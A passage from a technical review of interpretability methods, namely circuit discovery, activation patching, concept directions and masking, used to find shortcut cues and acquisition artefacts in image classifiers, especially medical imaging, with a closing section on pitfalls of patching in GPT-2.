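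The paper also describes a way to remove a shortcut, but it requires images sorted by the cue. For Waterbirds, Chen and colleagues found the features that a CLIP-based classifier used on water backgrounds and those it used on land. They kept the features common to both sets and replaced the others with their averages. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 98% to 95%. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen active features lowered accuracy on waterbirds over land to 22%. The paper doesn't report accuracy on landbirds over water, which would show whether the network had stopped using backgrounds or had just become more likely to output "waterbird".

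### Finding a circuit by patching connections

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is enough to reproduce a particular behaviour. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska and colleagues find circuits in vision transformers with a method called Vi-CD. The parts are attention heads and MLPs, and a connection is what one part contributes to the input of a later one. Vi-CD works as follows:

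1. Take 128 images of a class that the network classifies correctly, and a copy of each with the object removed by inpainting.
2. Start with a circuit that includes every connection.
3. Choose a connection and replace what it carries with the values from the inpainted copies.
4. If the score for the class, relative to other classes, hardly changes, remove the connection from the circuit and leave the replacement in place. Otherwise, restore the original values and keep the connection.
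5. Repeat for the remaining connections.

Testing every connection takes a lot of computation. Faster methods use gradients to estimate every patch's effect at once, but these estimates can be wrong for large changes. On a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, Vi-CD preserved nearly all of the network's accuracy on the chosen class while keeping fewer than 10% of the connections. EAP-IG, the best gradient-based method, needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. EAP, a simpler gradient-based method, did little better than removing connections at random.

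This accuracy is measured only on images of the chosen class. A circuit that output "zebra" for every image would score perfectly on zebras, so a high score doesn't show that the circuit can distinguish zebras from horses. The researchers partly address this by combining the circuits for two classes and testing the combination on images of both.

These class circuits can't reveal whether the network relies on the background, because the inpainted copies keep it. Żukowska and colleagues chose this design to get circuits for the objects themselves.

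They also looked for the circuits through which added text misleads CLIP. If someone writes "orange" across a photograph of a dog, CLIP may classify the picture as an orange. The researchers used images with and without added text to find the connections that carry the text's influence. They then calculated the average difference the text made to the activations along the circuit, and subtracted that pattern from the activations for new images wherever it appeared.

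| Added text | Text succeeds, before | Text succeeds, after | Accuracy on images with text, before | Accuracy on images with text, after | Accuracy on clean images, before | Accuracy on clean images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% | 2.8% | 34.7% | 50.0% | 57.0% | 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% | 1.6% | 34.7% | 49.1% | 57.1% | 55.7% |
| Words around the border | 39.5% | 3.1% | 34.4% | 45.0% | 57.1% | 49.9% |

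The text's success fell sharply partly by design, because the researchers reported results at the correction strength that reduced it by 90%. The loss of accuracy is more informative. For one large word, the correction recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the text and only slightly lowered accuracy on clean images. The loss was much larger when words surrounded the picture. The averages cover only 13 words that had proved effective, because some others, such as "projectile", almost never fooled the network.

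As a control, the team applied the same correction to an equal number of connections outside the circuit. This didn't weaken the text's influence until the network's general accuracy had begun to fall sharply, so the circuit does carry much of that influence.

The control gave a less clear result in another experiment, where CLIP had to match photographs with captions, some of which had weapon words inserted. Correcting the circuits for three kinds of gun reduced the rate of wrongly chosen captions from 11.7% to about 5%. Correcting random connections reduced it to about 9%, about 40% of the same improvement, so not all of the improvement can be credited to the circuits.

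### Why repeated runs find different circuits

Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times for each of ten classes, with a different sample of 128 images each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 80, the overlap is 80 / 120 = 0.67. Circuits for the same class typically had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8. About a third of the connections (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. Connections that start at attention heads were especially unstable.

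The researchers' main explanation is redundancy, meaning the network has several partly overlapping circuits that can do the same job. If two connections carry the same information about a bird feeder and either is enough, Vi-CD removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. A slightly different sample could lead it to keep the first connection instead. Both resulting circuits would reproduce the network's behaviour, but neither would include every connection that can carry the feeder's influence.

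The search also adds variation, since an early decision about one connection affects later ones. The overlap rose steadily as the team increased the sample from 8 to 128 images, which suggests some of the disagreement came from too few images. Redundancy may explain the rest, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

A connection that appears in every run is a better candidate for a shortcut than one that appears once, but the network may still use connections that are missing from a circuit. Switching off one circuit may leave a second route intact, so the classifier needs testing again on images with the cue.

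### Circuits that change between kinds of image

If a network recognises dogs in photographs by one route and dogs in paintings by another, it may depend on something specific to each kind of image. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) use this idea to predict how well networks will cope with unfamiliar images in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* ("OOD" stands for "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the training data). They find a circuit for each class in each kind of image and compare the circuits' structure, with 1 meaning identical. The score is

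alignment = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes

Suppose a network's circuits for dogs in photographs and dogs in paintings have a similarity of 0.8, as do its circuits for horses, while its circuits for different animals have a similarity of 0.3. The network's alignment is the difference, 0.5. This score falls if a class's circuit differs more between photographs and paintings, or if the circuits for different classes become more alike.

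The researchers tested 48 networks on PACS, a data set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They left out one kind of image at a time and used the others to predict which networks would do best on it. The rank correlation between alignment and accuracy on the left-out kind was 0.88, where 1 means both rank the networks in the same order. The correlation was 0.73 for accuracy on held-out images of the familiar kinds, and 0.58 for the best of three methods that compare activations.

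Banerjee and colleagues also compared alignment with two circuit-based scores from *Inside-Out* (2026), using vision transformers. On PACS, one of the scores, CSS, did better than alignment (0.98 versus 0.91), but it needs validation images unlike the training data. On two larger data sets, alignment did slightly better than both scores.

A developer could use low alignment to decide which network to investigate, and the similarities for individual classes to narrow the search. Neither identifies the cue, so someone would still have to find and test it. High alignment also doesn't guarantee that a network is free of shortcuts. If a cue works at every hospital, as the word PORTABLE probably does, a network that relies on it could have the same circuits everywhere.

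## What do these methods show about acquisition artefacts in medical images?

Medical images contain many traces of the equipment and the hospital that produced them. How well researchers can test a network's reliance on one of these traces depends largely on whether the trace has a specific location in the image.

### Local and diffuse artefacts

A *local* artefact, such as a side marker, a ruler, ink on the skin or a dark border, covers an identifiable part of the image. Chest drains, the tubes that let air or fluid out from around a lung, are also local. They come from treatment rather than image acquisition, but the same tests apply to them. A *diffuse* artefact, such as one caused by scanner noise, contrast, resolution or image-processing software, affects the whole image. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* and point out that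 a mask can't isolate a slight shift in colour or brightness.

Covering, inpainting or patching a region works for local artefacts because it leaves the rest of the image unchanged, but a diffuse artefact such as scanner noise is in every region. Suppose the noise adds 2 points to a disease score in a vision transformer with 196 image tokens. If all the tokens contribute equally, each adds about 0.01 points, which wouldn't stand out on a heat map. If the noise in a few tokens is enough to produce the full effect, dropping any one token doesn't reduce it.

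This problem remains even when the heat map is exact. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, divide a chest X-ray into 64 squares, run the same convolutional network on each square separately, and average the results:

Z = (1/64) Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub>

Here z<sub>i</sub> is the class score from square *i* alone, and Z is the class score for the whole X-ray. The model scores each square separately before averaging, so a side marker can't affect the score of a square on the lung. If the marker's square scores 32 and the others score 0, the final score is 0.5 and one square stands out on the map. If a scanner's contrast settings instead raise every square's score from 0 to 0.5, the final score is also 0.5, but no square stands out.

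The design reduces accuracy only slightly on average. Across the 14 labels of CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, the mean AUC was 0.902, compared with 0.911 for the same type of network applied to whole images. Pneumonia was the main exception. The network also can't combine distant signs, such as an enlarged heart and changes in both lungs, which together suggest congestion. However, its maps can expose local shortcuts. In one X-ray that the network wrongly labelled as a collapsed lung, the map traced the chest drain. A map shows which squares provide the evidence, but not which features within them matter, and a hospital would have to replace its existing classifier to get these maps.

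### Side markers, colour charts and rulers

Several early audits found local artefacts. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed that some networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on side markers or opaque areas at the image borders instead of signs of disease, according to Wienholt and colleagues.

Nauta and colleagues measured the effect of one artefact in skin photographs, coloured calibration charts, by both removing and adding them. They used 21,804 photographs from the ISIC archive, in which the charts appear beside 46% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. They trained VGG16, an older convolutional network, on 80% of the photographs. In the test images, they used inpainting to remove the charts beside benign lesions, and pasted charts beside malignant ones. They then trained a second network on photographs with the charts inpainted and repeated the tests.

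| Test images | Correct, original network | Correct, retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with chart | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The same images, chart removed | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, no chart | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| The same images, chart added | 19.1% | 51.2% |

The original network relied on the charts. Removing them made it classify about a fifth of the benign lesions as malignant, and adding them made it miss most of the cancers.

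The retrained network's training images contained no charts, but adding a chart to test images still lowered its accuracy on malignant lesions by about 33 percentage points. Inpainting the same areas had no such effect, so the drop wasn't simply due to the charts covering important skin. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the network responded unreliably to an unfamiliar object. If so, part of the original network's much larger drop in accuracy may have the same cause, in which case the insertion test overstates how much of that drop comes from the learned shortcut.

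The removal test also shows why editing images is better than comparing different patients. The original network correctly classified 78.8% of the benign lesions whose charts the researchers had removed, but only 53.7% of those photographed without a chart. The lesions photographed with charts were probably easier to recognise as benign. Comparing accuracy on photographs with and without charts would have counted this difference as part of the charts' effect.

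The same study has much less evidence about rulers. Ruler markings are more common beside malignant lesions. When the researchers inpainted random areas as a control, they happened to cover ruler markings in a few photographs, and the predicted probability of cancer fell. These examples suggest a second shortcut but don't show how often the network used it.

### From finding an artefact to re-testing the network

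Nauta and colleagues knew about the charts before they began. *Reveal2Revise* is a procedure that also covers the search for an artefact. Pahde and colleagues extended it and applied it to four medical data sets: skin photographs, images from inside the digestive tract, chest X-rays, and ECGs, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. It works as follows:

1. **Find candidates.** Group images by their relevance patterns, or group neurons by how the network uses them. A person inspects the unusual groups and decides which ones show an artefact.
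2. **Represent the artefact.** Use a few images with and without it to find its concept direction *h* in one layer.
3. **Find more examples.** Score every image by *h* · *a*, where *a* is the layer's activations for that image. A person checks the high-scoring images and corrects their labels, and the direction is then recalculated.
4. **Locate it.** Multiply each activation by the matching entry in *h*, and trace the result back to the pixels with relevance propagation. A threshold turns the resulting heat map into a mask.
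5. **Correct the network.** Either train it further with a penalty for using the artefact, or remove the artefact's direction from the activations during prediction.
6. **Test it again.** Compare accuracy on clean images with accuracy on images that have the artefact in every class.

Different methods worked best for different artefacts. In a ResNet-50 trained to recognise melanoma, grouping the pixel-level maps revealed the dark circle that some microscopes leave around a lesion. This method scattered the photographs with rulers, which formed a group only when the researchers used relevance patterns from a deeper layer. Grouping neurons revealed rulers and a bluish tint.

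The team planted a diffuse artefact in chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts by brightening them. It wasn't clearly visible among the groups of neurons, but grouping the images' relevance maps revealed it easily. Planted artefacts could also be too common to look unusual, as with a timestamp in the images of the digestive tract.

The third step found rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed. The fourth step was less reliable. The masks for the microscope circle covered only a small part of the dark area because the networks responded mainly to its edge. Brightness could not be outlined, so the researchers could not use a correction method that requires masks, but they could still use methods based on a concept direction.

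The final step is an intervention on the image, so it tests reliance more directly than the earlier ones. These are the results for a ResNet-50 after a correction called reactive P-ClArC, which removes the direction only from images that seem to contain the artefact:

| Data set and planted artefact | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the artefact in every class |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, microscope circle | 87% | 60% |
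| Digestive tract, timestamp | 97% | 92% |
| Chest X-rays, increased brightness | 81% | 76% |

Pahde and colleagues report that every correction improved accuracy on images with the artefact. But the corrected skin network still lost 27 points when the circle appeared in every class.

The two measures of success gave conflicting results for brightness. Accuracy fell by only 5 points, but TCAV, the concept test, still showed a clear sensitivity to the brightness direction. The share of predictions that the direction raised differed from the neutral value of 0.5 by 0.30, compared with 0.07 for the circle and 0.11 for the timestamp. The direction may have captured something besides brightness, or the remaining sensitivity may have been too weak to change many labels.

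### Hiding the part a doctor would examine

Researchers can also search for shortcuts without suspecting a particular artefact, by hiding the relevant anatomy and checking whether the classifier still works. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on five versions of the images: the full X-ray, two versions with the lungs blacked out (along their outline or in a rectangle), and two with only the lungs, cut out in the same two ways.

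The network trained on full X-rays had an AUC of 0.86 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) when the lungs were cut out along their outline. Its AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when it received only the lungs, and 0.91 when it received the whole rectangle around them. The network therefore relied heavily on information outside the lungs' outline, though much of it may have been close to the lungs.

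Networks trained without the rectangle still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident who examined images with the lungs hidden found only 2 of 35 conditions. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. These results suggest that the networks used information that a doctor would not normally use for a diagnosis.

These methods don't identify which information the classifier uses. Blacking out the lungs leaves drains, pacemakers, side markers and scanner noise, but also legitimate evidence such as the heart. If the black area follows the lungs' outline, it also reveals their shape, so blacking out a rectangle instead is a useful second test. A network trained on full X-rays may also respond to the black area itself, as Jain and colleagues' ResNet did in photographs.

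Sourget and colleagues also tested the networks on complete X-rays from an American collection. The networks trained without the rectangle did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58 for the five chest conditions and 0.49 to 0.58 across all tasks, including glaucoma. This fits the idea that they had learned cues specific to PadChest. But their training images also contained no lungs, so complete X-rays differed from what they were trained on.

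The team used SHAP to look for the cues. SHAP estimates how much each region contributes to a prediction by covering many combinations of regions. For enlarged hearts, it highlighted pacemakers as well as the heart. In images without lungs, it highlighted areas near the edges for no apparent reason. The researchers warn that SHAP maps and similar ones may miss noise from a particular scanner or its settings.

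Even a heat map that highlights the right place can mislead. In a second experiment, the team trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors recognise partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 with the disc hidden, which looked reassuring. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only one class, the AUC of the network trained on discs rose to 1.0. The network was responding to the size of the visible area, and disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. A heat map centred on the disc would not have revealed this.

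### Chest drains, scanners and the depth of a shortcut

Chest drains are a clear example of a medical shortcut. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so a network that recognises the drain is detecting patients who already have a diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier DenseNet-121 that had an AUC of 0.940 for collapsed lungs on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a similar cue in a model that had to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the model's top concepts was "wiring", which was active for pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads.

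Pedersen and colleagues looked for the depth at which such cues emerge in MedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and reports. Earlier work with planted shortcuts had found that diffuse noise affected early layers and a small red square affected late ones. The team attached 17 linear probes to MedCLIP's image encoder, a ResNet-50, and left the network unchanged. The probes predicted the disease, not the drain or scanner. At each depth, the researchers measured confidence as the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5.

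For collapsed lungs in NIH X-rays, the classifier's confidence stayed low until the thirteenth of 16 blocks and then rose, mostly for patients with the disease. The researchers consider this consistent with a local cue such as a drain. For the same disease in PadChest X-rays, confidence rose at the third block, which is consistent with diffuse differences between two manufacturers' scanners.

Neither result isolates the artefact. In the NIH data, confidence rose for patients with and without drains, so the late layers may have responded to the collapsed lung rather than the drain. The final probe's AUC was also similar for X-rays with drains (0.840) and without them (0.812). In PadChest, one manufacturer had only four positive X-rays in the test set, and its images also had an "R" in the corner, which is a local cue. Pedersen and colleagues therefore call the scanner result inconclusive.

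The drain labels were also unreliable. The researchers inspected five NIH X-rays labelled as having no drain and found drains in three of them. Such errors would make it harder for any method to separate the effect of the drain from that of the disease.

### Race in chest X-rays

Information about a patient's race is a particularly hard case. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists can't do. Later work found that the number of pixels at each grey level was enough to predict race, even though these counts don't include where anything is in the image.

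Some of the signal that networks use to predict a patient's race from X-rays may come from how the images were acquired. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite evidence that the position in which technicians take the X-ray contributes substantially to this signal. *RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays of White and Asian patients, also attributes networks' ability to predict race largely to non-biological confounds.

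Sutariya and Petersen tested whether simple image changes reduce the signal. They trained a DenseNet-121 on about 34,400 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR to diagnose diseases, froze it, and trained a new output layer to predict race from its activations. They compared unaltered X-rays with three altered versions. Masking blacked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, cropping kept a rectangle containing the lungs, and contrast adjustment evened out the contrast in small areas. The table shows AUCs on MIMIC-CXR and on CheXpert, which the network had not seen in training.

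| Images | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Diagnosis, MIMIC-CXR | Diagnosis, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropped | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Contrast adjusted | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Cropping made race harder to predict on CheXpert and barely affected diagnosis there. Masking reduced the race signal further but made diagnosis worse. On MIMIC-CXR, none of the changes made much difference, and no method removed the signal completely. These results are consistent with a diffuse cue, which would also be present in the parts of the image that masking and cropping keep.

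The new output layer is a probe, so it shows that the network represents race, but not that its diagnoses depend on race. Differences in diagnostic performance between racial groups don't show this either, because they can also come from age, sex or disease rates. Cropping reduced the average difference in AUC from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert but increased it from 0.033 to 0.035 on MIMIC-CXR. ICON decomposition could compare race with other recorded properties, but it isn't an intervention. Testing whether the diagnoses depend on race would require a second X-ray that differs only in the features associated with race, and nobody knows how to make one because there is no complete list of those features.

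### Edited X-rays

Image generators can produce comparison images with more specific changes. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) edits chest X-rays according to a written instruction, such as adding a mass to the upper right lung. Two doctors rated 93% of 800 edited X-rays as realistic. For six of the eight conditions, the requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of the images. The doctors saw no real X-rays for comparison, so the realism rating may be too high.

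Cooke and colleagues used the edits to look for shortcuts between diseases. When they added one condition to X-rays without findings, four existing networks often raised their probabilities for other conditions too. In Ark+, the less affected of the two large pretrained networks, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for all the other findings tested. They conclude that the networks use one disease as evidence for another, even when the two are unrelated.

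But the edits changed more than the requested finding. For most of the other conditions, 35% to 50% of the edited images also showed an enlarged heart, and for fluid in the lungs, 92% did. A network that reported an enlarged heart in one of these images could therefore have been right. Training a network on both real and edited X-rays improved its AUC on outside data for five of six conditions, which suggests that the edits are useful despite these side effects.

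RoentMod adds diseases, so these results don't measure reliance on acquisition artefacts. Testing whether a classifier relies on a drain or side marker would require changing that object while keeping the disease the same.

### Has anyone patched activations to test an artefact?

The evidence so far comes from changing images, reading activations or tracing relevance. Studies that patch activations between matched medical images to test the effect of a scanner, hospital or marker seem to be very rare. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) comes close. It describes its method as activation patching, but its experiments edit images and switch off attention heads rather than copy activations from one run into another.

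Researchers examined all 144 attention heads of a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ordinary photographs, using 200 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection. One head put up to 35% of its attention on a single token, almost three times the maximum for any other head. In 123 of the X-rays, it attended more than twice as strongly to the top left corner, which often contained printed text, as to the centre. When the researchers inpainted that corner, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in those 123 images and stayed about the same in the others, so the content of the corner influenced the head.

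Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched off the same head in a classifier trained on chest X-rays. If the head's attention to the corner influenced the diagnosis, switching it off should have changed more diagnoses in the images where the head attended to the corner. It didn't:

| Heads switched off | Diagnosis changed, corner-focused images | Diagnosis changed, other images |
|---|---|---|
| The one head | 4.9% | 5.2% |
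| Three heads | 9.8% | 11.7% |

A second classifier also showed no significant difference. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores information about the text in many places, so removing three heads isn't enough and tests of the output can't detect the shortcut. Such redundancy is possible, but a classifier that ignored the text would give the same results. The researchers measured how inpainting the text changed the head's attention but not how it changed the diagnosis, so the text's total effect on the diagnosis is unknown and may be zero.

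They also trained the network further on 200 chest X-rays, and the head still attended to the corner in 121 of the 123 images. The attention pattern therefore survived the training, but this again doesn't show that the diagnosis depended on it.

Activation patching could test their explanation. A researcher would first inpaint the text and measure the change in the class score. If the score changed, the researcher could copy the head's output from the inpainted run into the original run, first alone and then together with other heads' outputs. Unlike switching heads off, this would replace only what the inpainting had changed in their output.

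*X-Edit* (2026) restores activations in a medical vision transformer to decide which layers to edit when correcting the network's mistakes. It adds noise to an image's tokens, restores the output of one layer's MLP at a time, and measures how much the probability of the correct diagnosis recovers. It then edits the layers with the largest recovery. Like other noise-based tests, this one can't separate the effect of a marker from that of the disease.

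Diffuse artefacts need a different kind of image pair, and some already exist for microscope slides. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) found in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* that the choice of scanner still affects large pretrained networks for tissue images. *SCORPION* (2025) provides images of 480 tissue regions, each scanned on five machines and aligned by software. A researcher could measure how a class score changes between two scans of the same tissue, then patch one attention head or feature map at every position to find which parts of the network carry the difference. Small alignment errors would also affect the score, so the researcher would need to shift a single scan slightly and measure how much its score changes.

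For collections without repeated scans, Schnorrenberg, Ernsting and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Beyond the Lesion*, recommend checking how well an image's origin alone predicts the diagnosis. In their study of 245 slides of brain and spinal cord tissue from 186 patients, the link between origin and diagnosis could explain the networks' performance on the original task. When they restricted the task to finer distinctions between diagnoses within the same tissue category, this link could no longer explain the networks' performance, which was still better than chance. The check can identify data sets in which a good score is weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise the disease, but it can't show what the network uses.

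## When does an activation-patching result mislead?

A researcher can draw the wrong conclusion from an activation patch even when the code is correct. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from language models, where the method is much more common. The same arithmetic applies to image classifiers, but nobody knows how often each problem occurs in them.

### Overlapping and interdependent cues

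Suppose an X-ray contains two markers, and two networks would each give it a disease score of 1 without them. In the first network, either marker alone raises the score to 3, and adding the other changes nothing. In the second, the score rises to 3 only if both markers are present.

| Run | Score if either marker is enough | Score if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Original X-ray, with both markers | 3 | 3 |
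| First marker patched out | 3 | 1 |
| Second marker patched out | 3 | 1 |
| Both markers patched out | 1 | 1 |

If either marker is enough on its own, patching has the same problem as occlusion, because removing one marker shows no effect and only removing both shows the true effect of 2 points. If both markers are necessary, patching out either one removes the full 2 points. Each marker then gets full credit, and the separate effects add up to 4, twice the total effect.

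*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* expresses the problem as a difference between the two directions of patching:

effect of withdrawing = effect of restoring + interaction

interaction = s<sub>original</sub> − s<sub>restored</sub> − s<sub>withdrawn</sub> + s<sub>comparison</sub>

The interaction measures how much a part's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. For one marker, it is 3 − 3 − 3 + 1 = −2 when either is enough, and 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2 when both are needed. In the earlier ruler example, the interaction was the 0.75 points that appeared only when information about the ruler was present both inside and outside the ruler's tokens.

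The paper measures interactions in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. The task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the milk to" with the name that occurs only once. The metric is the difference between the model's scores for the two names, and the comparison sentences contain no repeated name. Over 1,000 pairs of sentences, the head with the largest effect when restored (2.575) ranked only twelfth when withdrawn, with an effect of 0.294. Restoring can also miss relevant heads. Nine heads that help the model detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 when withdrawn, but only one of them did when restored.

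Groups of heads were even less predictable. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered the score by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is disabled.

Interactions tend to be small when the two inputs are similar. Their size depends on how much the patched part changes, how much the rest of the network changes, and how nonlinear the later layers are. In a grammar task where the paired sentences differed by one word, withdrawing and restoring ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). The correlation was 0.509 in the name task and 0.15 for the same task in a larger GPT-2. This is another reason to match the comparison image closely, as long as it still differs in the cue under test.

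A researcher can look for interactions by patching in both directions. A large gap between the two effects shows that a part interacts with something, but not with what. Three of the model's backup heads had negative interactions, which suggested that they duplicated the main heads' work, but disabling the main heads barely changed the backup heads' effects. The only direct test is to patch the suspected parts together, and 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, without counting larger groups. Testing two suspected markers in an X-ray takes far fewer runs, so it helps to start from cues that someone can name.

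### Mixed states that no image produces

A patched layer may combine a ruler's tokens from one run with a lesion's tokens from another in a way that no real photograph would produce. The later layers then receive input unlike anything in training, and their output may not reflect how the network normally works.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is hard to avoid patching a network into a state that no real image produces. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the values that real images produce fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). One image gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the second activation from the second image into the first image gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. With enough pairs of images, patching individual activations will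 produce unnatural states unless the natural values fill a box aligned with the axes.

Patching can mislead when it creates an unnatural state that activates a part of the network that real images leave inactive. If the later layers ignore whatever is unusual about the state, claims about the output are unaffected. Grant and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small network with two classes, A and B. They added the average difference between the classes to the activations for B, which changed the answer to A. For one of the two B inputs, the whole score came from a unit that was inactive for every natural input of either class, so the changed answer didn't show that the difference carries the network's usual evidence for A. Moving the patched activations back into the range of real A inputs switched the unit off, and the answer no longer changed.

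The correction that Żukowska and colleagues used against misleading text also relies on an average difference, so it could have the same problem.

CAAP, the heat-map method that patches small blocks of a photograph into a blank image, creates especially unusual mixtures. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that the patched state "does not follow the standard activation distribution". They argue that vision transformers seem robust to this because the method still performs well. They also got similar scores with different blank images, which is some reassurance, but all the blanks lacked normal image content, so this check could miss a problem common to all of them.

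Grant and colleagues' work suggests several more direct checks:

- Measure how far the patched activations are from those of real images, and compare this with the distance between two samples of real images.
- Move the patched activations back into the natural range and see whether the effect remains.
- Look for units that are active in the patched run but inactive for real images.
- Repeat the patch in varied images, because an unnatural state may change the answer only in some of them.

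These checks reduce the risk but do not remove it. A patched state can be close to natural states and still activate a hidden pathway, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful departures from natural states apart from harmless ones.

### Directions that activate a dormant pathway

An image token may contain information about both a ruler and the skin beneath it. To change only the ruler information, a researcher can replace the part of the activations that lies along one direction:

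h<sub>patched</sub> = h<sub>target</sub> + (v · h<sub>source</sub> − v · h<sub>target</sub>) v

Here v is a vector of length 1, and the patch changes the activation only along v. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns v by adjusting it until the patch changes the output in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

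Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third. The first activation varies with x but has no influence on the output. The second could influence the output but is dormant, because it is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction that weights the first two activations equally, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output by using the variation in the first activation to switch on the second, which the network never uses. The result could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the patch has found where the network stores x.

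Similarly, a direction in a mole classifier could combine two activations. One detects rulers but affects nothing, and the other is dormant but can raise the "malignant" score. Patching along this direction would make the score respond to rulers even if the classifier normally ignored them.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task. They learned one direction in an MLP's activations and another in the main vector passed between layers. The table shows what percentage of the score difference between the correct and wrong names each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model favoured the wrong name on average.

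| What was patched | MLP | Main vector |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that has no effect on the next step of the computation. For the direction in the main vector, it is the part that has no effect on the three heads most responsible for the answer. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer. The researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so a successful search is weak evidence that the network had learned anything in the MLP. The direction in the main vector passed the same tests, so the method can also give sound results.

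In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, object to the word "illusion". They argue that these pathways are real properties of the network, and that useful directions often have a part that later computation ignores.

They also argue that the test would reject the third activation alone, which is the correct direction in the number-copying network. After they remove its disconnected part, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the remaining direction has a length of only about 0.45, and the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling it brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same two steps, so this small network can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

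Wu and colleagues' objections to the language-model experiments are stronger. The MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failed search. A direction in the main vector did so in about 70%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of the model share this task, so one part can matter without changing the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on recalling facts, for learning each direction from a single pair of facts, because such a direction may work only for that pair. This criticism doesn't apply to the name experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

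Whether to call the effect an illusion depends partly on the question. A dormant pathway is a real part of what a network can do, but someone auditing a classifier wants to know what it normally does. An audit therefore needs other tests to support a successful direction patch. The easiest is to patch all the activations at the same location. If this has no effect, the direction patch may have activated a dormant pathway, although two opposing effects could also have cancelled out.

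### Estimating patches from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every part of the network. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients:

estimated effect = (h<sub>source</sub> − h<sub>target</sub>) · ∇<sub>h</sub>s

The gradient comes from the target run. Nanda calculates in *Attribution Patching* that this method would be about 30,000 times faster than exact patching for every attention head at every position of a 100-token text in GPT-2 XL. Nanda recommends using it to find candidates to test exactly, and warns that it works poorly for large pieces such as the whole vector passed between layers.

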